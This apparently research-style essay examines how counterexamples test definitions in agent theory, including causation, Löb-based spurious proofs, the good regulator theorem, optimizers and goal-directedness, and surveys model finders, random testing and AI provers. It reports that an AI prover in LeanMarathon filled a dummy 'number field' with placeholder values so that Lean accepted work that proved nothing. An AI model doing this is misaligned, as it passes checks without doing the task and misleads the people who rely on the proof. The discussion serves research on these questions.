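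Suzy's throw passes under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw fails the second condition, because the bottle survives if we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw but return the variable "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to its actual value of "no".

Mark Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. The death is therefore D = (A and B) or C, where each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In fact, A loads the gun (A = 1), B does not shoot (B = 0), and C does (C = 1). C killed the prisoner, and A's loading had nothing to do with it. But in the contingency where B shoots and C does not, the prisoner dies only if A loads the gun.

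| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2001 contingency, gun loaded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2001 contingency, gun not loaded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra check added in 2005 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 version, gun not loaded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under that contingency, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not. Both conditions therefore hold, and A counts as a cause under the 2001 definition.

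Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision strengthened the second condition by requiring that the outcome still occur when only some of the imagined changes are in force. If C does not shoot and B behaves as B actually did, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, so A is no longer a cause. This is close to monster-barring, because the new clause tightens the definition just enough to exclude the awkward case. Further awkward cases soon appeared. In a 17–2 vote, the two losing voters are not causes of the winner's victory, but the 2005 definition makes them causes if there is also a third candidate for whom nobody votes. This is because one can imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate, which leaves a 9–8 race that either losing voter could tie by switching to that candidate too.

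The 2005 revision also lost a property of the 2001 definition, under which a cause is always a single event and never a combination of events. Halpern and Pearl said that the revision kept this property, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that it did not.

Halpern's 2015 version rules out the objectionable step in the reasoning that made A a cause, namely imagining that B shot when B did not. It allows a contingency only to hold variables at their actual values. With B and C fixed as they were, the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun. This restriction also makes the second condition hold automatically, so Halpern drops it. The revision is much closer to lemma-incorporation and, as Lakatos would have predicted, it also handles the election and several other cases that did not motivate it. But it has some odd consequences. For example, if lightning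 and a dropped match each suffice to burn down a forest, neither is a cause by itself, only the two together.

A third response keeps the 2001 definition and changes the model of the story. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) adds a variable E for "A loads and B shoots", so that D = E or C. Returning E to its actual value of 0 blocks the bad verdict. This resembles monster-adjustment, in which the defender counts the faces of the star polyhedron differently. The paper proves that adding a suitable variable can always remove this kind of disagreement between the 2001 and 2005 definitions. That makes the 2001 definition hard to refute, since its defender can answer each such counterexample by saying the model left something out.

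Some cases remain unsettled under every version. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Halpern does not know whether the second company should count as a cause, and says there is "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one".

### A proof that makes itself true

An agent that compares its options needs a meaning for "if I took this action". Under one candidate definition, "if I took action a, I would get u" means "it is provable that if I take a, I get u". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this definition fails in a problem that should be trivial. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays the agent the amount it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence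 of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". No proof of P should exist, because $10 is more than $5. But an agent that searches for long enough finds one and takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

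1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is now true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own formal system can carry out this argument.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
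5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Every step is valid. The fault is in the definition, which lets a prediction about the $10 bill be true just because the agent leaves the bill on the table.

Benja Fallenstein first saw the danger, and Vladimir Slepnev constructed an explicit example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is a decision theory that such agents were meant to implement). Slepnev pointed out that searching for short proofs first is not a reliable fix. It helps when the genuine proof that $10 is better is short, but if the world performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, that proof has to include the calculation and becomes longer, while the spurious proof does not.

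A better repair targets step 2. Under the "chicken rule", which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes as a fix for proof-based agents, an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes it. A consistent agent can then never prove that it will leave the $10, so the argument fails. This is lemma-incorporation, because it makes the absence of a step that the bad proof needs a condition on agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) targets step 4 instead. It lists the logical principles from which Löb's theorem follows and proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the trouble the theorem causes for agents that reason about themselves.

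For agents that learn from experience, the counterpart of the chicken rule is to occasionally take each action at random to learn its results. Demski and Garrabrant also have a counterexample to this. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer can't predict a random theft, so the agent may get away with one and learn that stealing is profitable. If the agent planned to steal, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject it. Random trials can therefore mislead an agent about what would happen if it took the same action deliberately.

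Scott Garrabrant conjectured that such "if" sentences could be judged by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case where a consequence passes this test but does not intuitively follow. The paper then has to argue that readers should trust their intuition rather than conclude that the example has stretched it too far. Lakatos's pupils had the same disagreement about whether to accept the picture frame as a counterexample.

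### The regulator that models nothing

A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does for room temperature. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. If so, every competent agent would contain a model of its world.

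The proof establishes much less. Let S be the state of the system and R the regulator's response, which together determine the outcome. A regulator is successful if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, and simple if it uses no needless randomness. The theorem states that if a regulator is both, R is a function of S, so the same state always gets the same response, and this is all that being a "model" of S means here.

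Suppose a regulator controls a shutter and must keep a room equally dark all day. Keeping the shutter closed works at every hour. This response is a constant function of the sunlight, so the closed shutter counts as a model of the sun under the good regulator theorem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem's claim is "simply false" if "model" has its usual meaning of something that reconstructs a system's variables from information about them. The mathematician John Baez had raised doubts in 2016, when the theorem's original paper was 46 years old and widely cited.

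Wentworth's repair has two stages. In the first, the regulator sees only some evidence X about S, not S itself, and maximizes expected utility. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* states that, without needless randomness, the regulator's action depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the states given X. Two pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior therefore get the same action. This is an improvement, but the closed shutter still qualifies because its action never changes.

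The second stage adds a bottleneck. The regulator sees X, has to store a summary of it in limited memory, and only later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. For example, someone reads a barometer in the morning and may write one short note. If the only possible task is hanging out the washing, they can write "yes" or "no". If the task might also be watering the garden or betting on rain at any odds, they have to write down the probability of rain. With a rich enough set of tasks, the smallest adequate memory has to hold the entire posterior, which is a model in the ordinary sense. The shutter shows that the original proof doesn't require a regulator to distinguish states that call for the same response. Wentworth's condition adds that requirement, which makes the revision a case of lemma-incorporation.

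Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, took the opposite approach and loosened the notion of a model. They point out that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. Their theorem is that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as it receives input. The beliefs may be trivial, as the shutter's would be. This is monster-adjustment. It keeps the theorem general, but whether a system "has a model" then depends partly on how an observer chooses to look at it.

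### The bottle cap again

A bottle cap satisfies an early definition of an optimizer, because a bottle holds far more water with its cap than without it. Filan, who proposed this counterexample, gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. The definition could be narrowed to things too complicated to describe simply, which would exclude a rigid disc like the cap. But Filan's second example, a human liver, is complicated. Without a liver, its owner would die and stop earning money, so the liver would still count as an optimizer of its owner's bank balance.

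Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* proposed a definition intended to settle both cases. It defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, and does so despite disturbances. The bottle does not meet this definition because it only keeps water where it already is, and spilled water does not go back in.

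Flint's definition also changes what can be an optimizer. The old definition applied to a part, such as the cap, that optimized something else. Flint's applies to the whole system, made up of the part and everything it acts on. Delta made a similar move in Lakatos's dialogue by redefining a polyhedron as a surface instead of a solid. Flint's repair is also monster-barring, because there was no theorem whose proof could have suggested the new condition.

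It is also easier to evade than it looks, because Flint gives no rule for choosing the range of starting configurations or for how much smaller the target must be. Suppose we start from all the ways drops of water can cling to the inside of the capped bottle. The drops run down and collect at the bottom, and do so again if someone shakes the bottle. With that starting range, the bottle is an optimizing system after all.

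Filan had in any case hoped for a definition based on mechanism, because Filan considers agency a fact about how a system works inside. Flint's definition classifies the cap and the liver as Filan wanted, but it refers only to where a system ends up.

### Which bad examples could a machine have found?

| Definition | Bad example | Response, in Lakatos's terms | How a machine could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
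| Pareto optimality | every policy | surrender | proof |
| Actual cause | the unfired gun | monster-barring (2005), lemma-incorporation (2015), monster-adjustment (extra variable) | finite search, plus a human verdict |
| Provable "if" | the self-fulfilling proof | lemma-incorporation | proof |
| Regulator as model | the closed shutter | lemma-incorporation (Wentworth), monster-adjustment (Virgo and colleagues) | finite search, once somebody defines "model" more strictly |
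| Optimizer | the bottle cap | monster-barring | human judgement |

The unfired gun is the easiest counterexample to search for. With A, B and C set from outside and D depending on them, there are 256 possible rules for D and 8 possible situations for each, which makes 2,048 cases. A laptop could apply the 2001 definition to all of them almost instantly. It is harder to know which answers are wrong. A program could list every case where the definition and the but-for test give different answers, but the list would include the forest fire with two sufficient causes, where the answers should differ. Somebody would still have to read the list and notice that the answer for the unfired gun is absurd. If there are two rival definitions, the program can list the cases where their answers differ, and that list is probably more useful.

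The 2005 revision lost the property that a cause is always a single event, and showing this required no such judgement. The claim and the definition are both exact, so a small counterexample refutes the claim. Halpern's correction appeared three years after the mistaken claim, and a model finder could plausibly have found the counterexample before publication.

Pareto optimality ranges over infinitely many environments, so no finite search can show that every policy satisfies it. A search over a toy version, with two actions and a handful of environments, would have found no policy that failed, which would have been a strong hint. The proof is half a page long. For the $5 problem, a search could find actual counterexamples. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies agents that cooperate only if they can prove certain statements about each other, and gives an algorithm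 for working out what any two of them will do. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the results. A similar program could run through many small decision problems and report each one in which an agent takes the smaller payment, which is indisputably the wrong choice.

The regulator theorem is true, so a model finder would have found no counterexample to it. However, its formal condition did not match the word "model" in the paper's title. If somebody had written down that a model must allow one to recover the state of the system, a search over systems with two states would have immediately returned the constant response as a counterexample. Baez and Wentworth supplied that requirement, but only after nearly half a century. The bottle cap counterexample would be harder to find this way, because a program would need information about bottles and about the fact that people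 do not think of caps as steering anything.

In each of these five cases, somebody found a counterexample and published it. We can infer little from them about how many flawed definitions are still in use, or how many a machine would find that people have missed.

### Does agent theory need experiments?

All five definitions failed on mathematical grounds or because they conflicted with someone's intuition. Nobody refuted one by building an agent and watching it misbehave, and critics regard this lack of experiments as the field's main weakness. The fullest debate about it took place in August 2025 in the replies to Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*. Altair had written that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work, which consists of reading mathematics, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems. In Altair's view, the agents that matter did not exist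 yet, existing AI models did not show the phenomenon in question, and researchers needed to better understand what they already knew.

An anonymous commenter, who wrote the longest reply, argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and that people can tell them apart only by observation. The commenter added that people overrate elegant theory because they remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful. Altair had compared agent theory to the theory of computation, but the commenter replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can already observe humans and current AI models behaving like agents in some ways and not in others, and that a theory of agents should specify which. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string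 theory, which physicists also find very difficult to test.

A commenter called aysja replied that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all began with thought rather than data, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The anonymous commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and corrected their flaws. Altair then narrowed the original claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like training a neural network, not every kind of contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether the assumptions match the world and intends to test the theory as soon as it makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, though, there was no theory to test.

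Altair had described Alan Turing as working out the nature of computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted to not being very confident about this. If the commenters are right, the example still helps Altair in one way, because a theory developed without a practical purpose later fitted real machines. But it is also the kind of memorable success that the anonymous commenter had warned about.

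In the replies to *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth wrote that theory had suggested language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution, which favors simple programs in the same way AIXI does. Somebody had already tested this, and the models apparently are good at it. The prediction is about real systems, but it concerns how language models predict and would not help choose between two definitions of an agent. Mateusz Bagiński took a position in between. If agency resembles computation, whiteboards and Lean code may be enough. If it resembles the complex systems that biologists study, researchers will also have to observe and simulate. Bagiński did not think anyone knew yet which it was.

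The five cases support Altair's view that a definition can be rejected without experiments. No experiment could have shown that every policy is Pareto optimal, and none was needed. But the cases also support the critics' view that accepting a definition requires observation. Wentworth's repaired theorem applies to regulators with limited memory and a wide variety of tasks, and only observation can establish whether a brain or a language model is that kind of regulator.

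Researchers can also measure the intuitions they test definitions against. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* cites experiments in which people asked to pick out causes seem to favour the one whose supporting contingency is the most normal. A definition of actual cause can therefore conflict with other people's judgments as well as its author's. Surveys asking whether thermostats and bottle caps are agents would be cheap to run, but they would show how people use the word "agent", and that ordinary concept may not be the one that a theory of dangerous AI systems needs.

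Faster provers do not resolve the critics' complaint, and could make it more pressing. The anonymous commenter feared that a theorist can prove theorems indefinitely without discovering that the theory describes nothing real. A prover makes that easier, unless some of the requirements it tests come from observing actual agents.

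## How search tools and provers look for counterexamples

Every automated method of finding a counterexample starts by negating the claim. If the claim is that everything with property H also has property C, the tool looks for something with H but not C. The methods differ in how they search and in how much a researcher can conclude when they find nothing.

### Model finders

Suppose somebody calls an agent consistent if it never prefers both x to y and y to x, and they expect to prove that a consistent agent's preferences never form a cycle. A model finder tests this in five steps.

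1. It fixes the number of options, starting with one. Suppose it has reached three, called a, b and c.
2. It creates a yes-or-no variable for each ordered pair of options, which makes nine. The variable ab is true if the agent prefers a to b.
3. It writes the assumption and the negated conclusion as constraints. The assumption becomes "not both ab and ba", and likewise for the other pairs. The negated conclusion is that some circle exists, for example that ab, bc and ca are all true.
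4. It passes the constraints to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of constraints all at once.
5. It translates the answer back. Here ab, bc and ca are true and the other six variables are false, so the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

The solver finds no counterexample with one or two options, so the smallest has three. The definition of consistency needs another condition, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c).

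According to Blanchette and Nipkow (2010), William McCune pioneered this method in his program MACE. Its successor, Mace4, also fixes a size but searches directly instead of translating the problem for a SAT solver. Blanchette and Nipkow's own model finder, Nitpick, runs automatically when an Isabelle user enters a new formula to prove. It shares its search engine with Alloy, a language for describing software designs. Trying every combination is impractical for all but the smallest problems, since five relations among five objects can take about 10³⁷ combinations of values. A SAT solver can usually rule out large groups of combinations at once.

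Blanchette and Nipkow tried Nitpick on a definition they had deliberately damaged. The definition classifies a computer command as "High" if it changes only private variables. They deleted a condition, so that for two commands in sequence the definition checked only the first. Nitpick then refuted the theorem that High commands never change public variables. Its counterexample was a command that does nothing, followed by one that overwrites a public variable. Because the second command causes the failure, the counterexample comes close to identifying the missing condition.

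### How far to trust small cases

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't rule out larger ones, but users usually find it reassuring because of the small-scope hypothesis, which says that most flaws already appear in some small case. Case studies with Alloy support the hypothesis by checking afterwards what size would have been enough to reveal every flaw found. This evidence is a little circular, since a flaw that needs a larger case than anyone tried would not have been found.

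Checking time grows quickly as cases get larger. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) timed checks of several software designs and found that allowing one more object of each type multiplied the time by a large factor, at least ten for some versions of a course-management system. The paper settled on a limit of three objects of each type, which is also Alloy's default.

Little theory explains why small cases should be enough. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives a partial explanation for programs that do essentially the same thing to a smaller version of their input. If such a program fails on a large input, it also fails on a smaller version of that input.

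For some kinds of claim, mathematicians can prove, rather than assume, that checking cases up to a certain size is enough. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* describes a threshold size for certain formulas. If no counterexample exists at that size, none exists at any size. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) proves a similar result for a restricted class of properties of programs that convert one software model into another. With the tool in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024), the user proposes a threshold and a rule for deleting an object from a larger system, and a solver checks conditions that would make the threshold valid. Nobody seems to have such a theorem for definitions in agent theory, though one might not be hard to prove for a narrow enough class of toy worlds.

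Some claims fail only in infinite cases, which is a more serious problem for agent theory. Suppose we add transitivity to the definition of consistency and claim that a consistent agent always has a best option, meaning that it prefers no other option to that one. This is true for any finite number of options above zero, so a model finder that tries only finite sets will never refute it. But an agent that prefers more money to less, and can ask for any whole number of dollars, has no best option.

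Nitpick keeps the first few whole numbers and treats the rest as unknown, so it can't confirm that every amount has a better one. At most, it reports a "potential" counterexample for somebody to check. Agent theory has many claims like this, because its agents often act forever or face infinitely many possible environments.

### Random tests

Random testing is a cruder method in which the tool picks random values, checks whether the claim holds for them, and repeats. The best-known version is QuickCheck, for the programming language Haskell. Isabelle has its own Quickcheck, and Lean has Plausible. For example, random testing in Lean quickly finds a counterexample to the claim that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 is 0, and the left-hand side is 5 when a is 2 and b is 5.

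Any counterexample that Quickcheck reports is real, as Blanchette and Nipkow point out, but a run that finds none can be very weak evidence for the claim being tested. Suppose the tool tests the claim about circular preferences again, with three options and nine variables set by coin toss. Only 27 of the 512 possible outcomes satisfy the assumption that preferences never go both ways, and only 2 of those contain a circle. Each attempt therefore has a 1 in 256 chance of finding a counterexample, and about two-thirds of runs of 100 attempts find none. In a typical run, about 95 of the 100 attempts violate the assumption and so don't test the claim. If the tool instead chooses only among the 27 outcomes that satisfy the assumption, fewer than one run in 2,000 fails to find a counterexample. A report that a definition passed random testing should therefore state how many tests satisfied the assumptions.

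A computer must also be able to evaluate the claim, which rules out many statements about "all" or "some" members of an infinite set. It makes sense to run both Quickcheck and Nitpick, because which one refutes more claims varies by library. Blanchette and Nipkow compared them on theorems corrupted by swapping symbols, using 200 from each of several Isabelle libraries. In a library on real-valued functions, whose arithmetic Nitpick handles poorly, Quickcheck refuted 43 and Nitpick 26. In a topology library, Quickcheck could not run any of the statements, and Nitpick refuted 139.

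### Maximizing the violation

Some claims are inequalities, and then a search can measure how close it is to a counterexample. Suppose an agent can have 1 point today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and x points tomorrow. Somebody claims that an agent that always takes the larger reward today earns at least half of the best possible total. Such an agent earns 1, so the amount by which the claim fails, called the margin, is

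margin = ½ × max(1, x) − 1.

A positive margin refutes the claim. At x = 1.5 the margin is −0.25, at x = 2 it is 0, and at x = 3 it is 0.5. A program that keeps changing x in whichever direction raises the margin will soon pass 2. If it starts below x = 1, though, the margin is −0.5 everywhere nearby, so comparing nearby values doesn't show which direction to move. Practical methods therefore add randomness. Simulated annealing, for example, accepts many changes that lower the margin at the start of the search and fewer later.

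Researchers use this method heavily on graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes programs that learn by trial and reward which edges to add or delete. The main reward depends on how far the graph violates the conjecture, with smaller rewards for keeping the graph connected and penalties for making it too complicated.

*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) gives the fullest recent account. The system generates conjectured inequalities about graphs, tests them on about 348,000 stored graphs, and then runs six search methods on the survivors. In one early pass, 1,249 of 3,959 conjectures failed. Stored and randomly generated graphs refuted 1,243 of them, and the search methods refuted the other six. This comparison is unfair to the search methods, because they were run only on conjectures that the stored graphs had failed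 to refute, and Pastorek had not tuned them. The result still suggests that a good collection of awkward objects is worth having. Agent theorists could build one with little effort by writing rocks, thermostats and bottle caps as formal objects and testing every new definition on all of them.

When the search finds nothing, it may have got stuck at a local peak in the margin, or the counterexample may be larger than any graph tried. Pastorek therefore treats survival as a statement about the evidence so far. A positive margin also needs checking, because an apparent counterexample to a well-established conjecture almost always comes from an error in the program's calculations.

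This method also needs a claim with a number in it. Filan's definition of an optimizer compares two values of an objective, so a program could search for objects for which those values differ greatly. "Is an agent" involves no such number unless somebody defines degrees of agency.

### Provers that try to prove the negation

A prover refutes a claim by proving the negation of the whole claim. The negation of "every consistent agent has a best option" is "some consistent agent has no best option", not "every consistent agent lacks a best option", which, like the original claim, is false. In its instructions for an AI prover, *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) recommends putting "not" in front of the entire statement, with every assumption inside it, to avoid this mistake.

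In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guess a counterexample by informal reasoning, and then a model to write a Lean proof that the guess meets the assumptions and violates the conclusion. They made about 575,000 training problems by taking proved theorems and deleting one assumption from each. If the theorem depends on the deleted assumption, the remaining claim is false, and any counterexample to it must violate that assumption.

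Researchers could test a definition the same way, by deleting each clause in turn and checking whether the theorems still hold. If a prover can still prove them all, the clause may be unnecessary. If it finds a counterexample, they learn what the clause was for. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a prover of the same name from the company Harmonic, reports results of both kinds. Given exercises from several chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, the prover found explicit counterexamples to four and proved all the others, two of them without needing one of the stated assumptions.

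Provers can also refute claims that fail only in infinite cases. For the agent that likes money, the one-line proof is that the agent prefers n + 1 to any amount n. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a plasma physics project, reports that Aristotle refuted claims that fail on Vitali sets, which are sets of real numbers so irregular that no one can assign them a length. A finite search or random test could not have produced a Vitali set.

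The same project sent 220 statements to Aristotle, which proved 111, disproved 28, and left 81 unresolved. A typical proof took 9 minutes and a typical disproof took 29. The unresolved statements typically took 5.6 hours, because Aristotle kept searching until its time ran out. If a search is still running after an hour or two, the statement is probably a hard one, but the running time doesn't show whether it is true.

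Repeated failure to prove a statement is a good reason to look at it again, although the instructions in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* forbid the inference "I cannot prove it, so it must be false". In *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalizes part of statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of review by an AI system. The system kept leaving their proofs unfinished and proposing larger and larger rewrites, until a person built counterexamples by hand. Asking the system to prove the negations might have avoided the rewrites.

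### Which policies have a goal?

This example uses an invented world small enough to check by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always work. A policy picks one action for each state, so there are four policies. Rewards can depend on both the state and the action, and later rewards count for less. Under the candidate definition, a policy is goal-directed if some reward function makes it optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more from either starting state.

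When a model finder searches for a policy that fails the definition, it finds none. If the user then requests a suitable reward function for each of the four policies, the tool can return the same one every time, a reward of zero for everything. Russell and Ng noticed this loophole. A person still has to decide that it matters, which is easy in this case.

The obvious repair is to require that the policy be *uniquely* optimal, so that every other policy earns less from at least one starting state, but all four policies still pass. Zero rewards no longer work because the policies tie, so the machine returns a different reward function for each policy, which gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. The policy then earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less when it starts from a state where the two differ.

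One might object that these rewards merely copy the policy, and that a real goal concerns how the world is. The next version therefore still requires a unique optimal policy, but the reward can depend only on the current state. Let r₀ and r₁ be the rewards for being in states 0 and 1. An agent can reach either state in one step, so the only optimal policy is "always go to 0" if r₀ is larger and "always go to 1" if r₁ is larger. If they are equal, all four policies tie and none is uniquely optimal. Only the order of r₀ and r₁ matters, so a search that tries only the values 0 and 1 covers every possible reward.

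| Policy | From 0, go to | From 1, go to | Optimal for some reward | Uniquely optimal | Uniquely optimal, rewards on states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Always go to 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stay put | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Patrol | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |

The last version excludes two policies, staying put and patrolling between two rooms. Few people would object to excluding the first, since a rock also stays put. Patrolling looks goal-directed, since it is what a night watchman does. The machine can list both exclusions, but a person has to judge that the first is right and the second is wrong. Somebody could disagree about the second, since a pendulum also alternates between two sides.

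Alignment researchers have had much the same argument about real agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, meaning that they will act as if they maximize the expected value of some utility function, because incoherent agents make avoidable losses. Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This is the copying reward from the two-state world. On Shah's view, we can't infer whether an AI system pursues goals in the worrying sense from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

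Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), largely sided with Shah and examined two ways to make Yudkowsky's claim precise. In the example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends on the whole history of the world, the traveller may like round trips, and no behaviour counts as incoherent. If utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment, the traveller has wasted $150. But the second version also rules out some sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world in a given year may hold no reliable record of whether anyone read it in earlier years. The goal of patrolling is ruled out for the same reason, since the watchman's position at one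 moment does not reveal whether the watchman is patrolling.

We can try to make the patrol pass by adding a memory, so that the state consists of the previous room and the current one. A reward of 1 whenever the two rooms differ then makes patrolling uniquely optimal. But the memory also makes the copying rewards possible again, because "the current room is the one this policy would have chosen from the previous room" is now a fact about the current state. All four original policies therefore pass again. Ngo noticed this problem in the travel example. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so strictly speaking never returns to the same state, and no series of choices is incoherent. To prevent this, somebody has to specify which differences between states count.

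Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use Shah's informal, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. In a later note on the essay, Ngo was no longer confident in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The title concerns what pushes agents towards having goals, and nothing in the two-state world pushes a policy to change. Testing Grace's claim there would require adding a process that trains or selects policies, and choosing its rewards. A process that rewards being in particular states will favour "always go to 0" or "always go to 1" over the patrol, while one that rewards copying a given policy can produce any of the four policies.

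Another repair would be to require the reward function to be simpler than the policy. In a maze, "reach the exit" is much shorter than the list of turns that gets you there, whereas a copying reward is as long as the list. The two-state world is too small to test this requirement, because every goal in it is one step away and describing the goal takes as long as describing the policy. Someone who relied on the small-scope hypothesis here would therefore reject a promising definition.

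### Testing a definition for vacuity

A researcher can test whether a definition is vacuous before trying to prove anything interesting about it. One test is to search for an object that fails the definition. If a prover proves that every object satisfies it, as with Pareto optimality and the first two versions of goal-directedness, the definition excludes nothing. If the tool finds neither a failing object nor such a proof, the question remains open.

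The opposite test is to look for an object that satisfies the definition. Leike and Hutter's discussion of AIXI includes a definition that fails this test. It requires an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment, which no policy can do.

A theorem's assumptions should be tested separately, by dropping the conclusion and trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Suppose a theorem assumes that an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and that it always prefers the option with higher utility. The utilities would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible. No such agent exists, so the theorem would be vacuously true whatever its conclusion. The contradiction is easy to spot among these four assumptions, but it would be harder to spot among thirty. If the search finds no contradiction, the assumptions may still be inconsistent, but finding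 one example that satisfies all of them proves that they are consistent.

The example should not be degenerate. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The disproof uses number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, and Lean's library lacks much of the theory it needs about them. The system created a dummy record, called it a number field and filled in placeholder values. Lean accepted this because it broke no rule of logic, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run later stalled at geometric steps that needed their properties.

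A conjecture can also be vacuous because of how a definition restricts its subject. One of Pastorek's surviving conjectures was that a graph whose radius is at most k is connected. The radius is defined only for connected graphs, so no search could have refuted the conjecture.

A more demanding test uses familiar objects. The researcher first lists some objects that must satisfy the definition and some that must not, and the machine then checks each one. The states-only version of goal-directedness passes the basic vacuity tests, because "always go to 0" satisfies it and "stay put" does not. But it would fail this test if the researcher had listed the night watchman as an object that must satisfy it.

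## A worked case from agent theory: natural latents

In October 2025 a numerical search refuted a published theorem in agent theory. The theorem concerned natural latents, a proposed definition of the concepts that two minds can be certain to share. The people involved posted their doubts, wrong guesses and repairs as they went, so we can follow the counterexample from its discovery to the changes it led to.

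### When must two agents share a concept?

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them differently. Their explanations use latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice can check about her own latent variable to guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the question is when a human concept must have a counterpart inside the AI.

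Call the observations X₁ and X₂ and the latent variable Λ. The answer has two conditions.

- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of a die with an unknown bias, the bias is a mediator, because one batch helps to predict the other only by revealing the bias.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because either patch shows it.

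A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you no information about those in a distant chunk.

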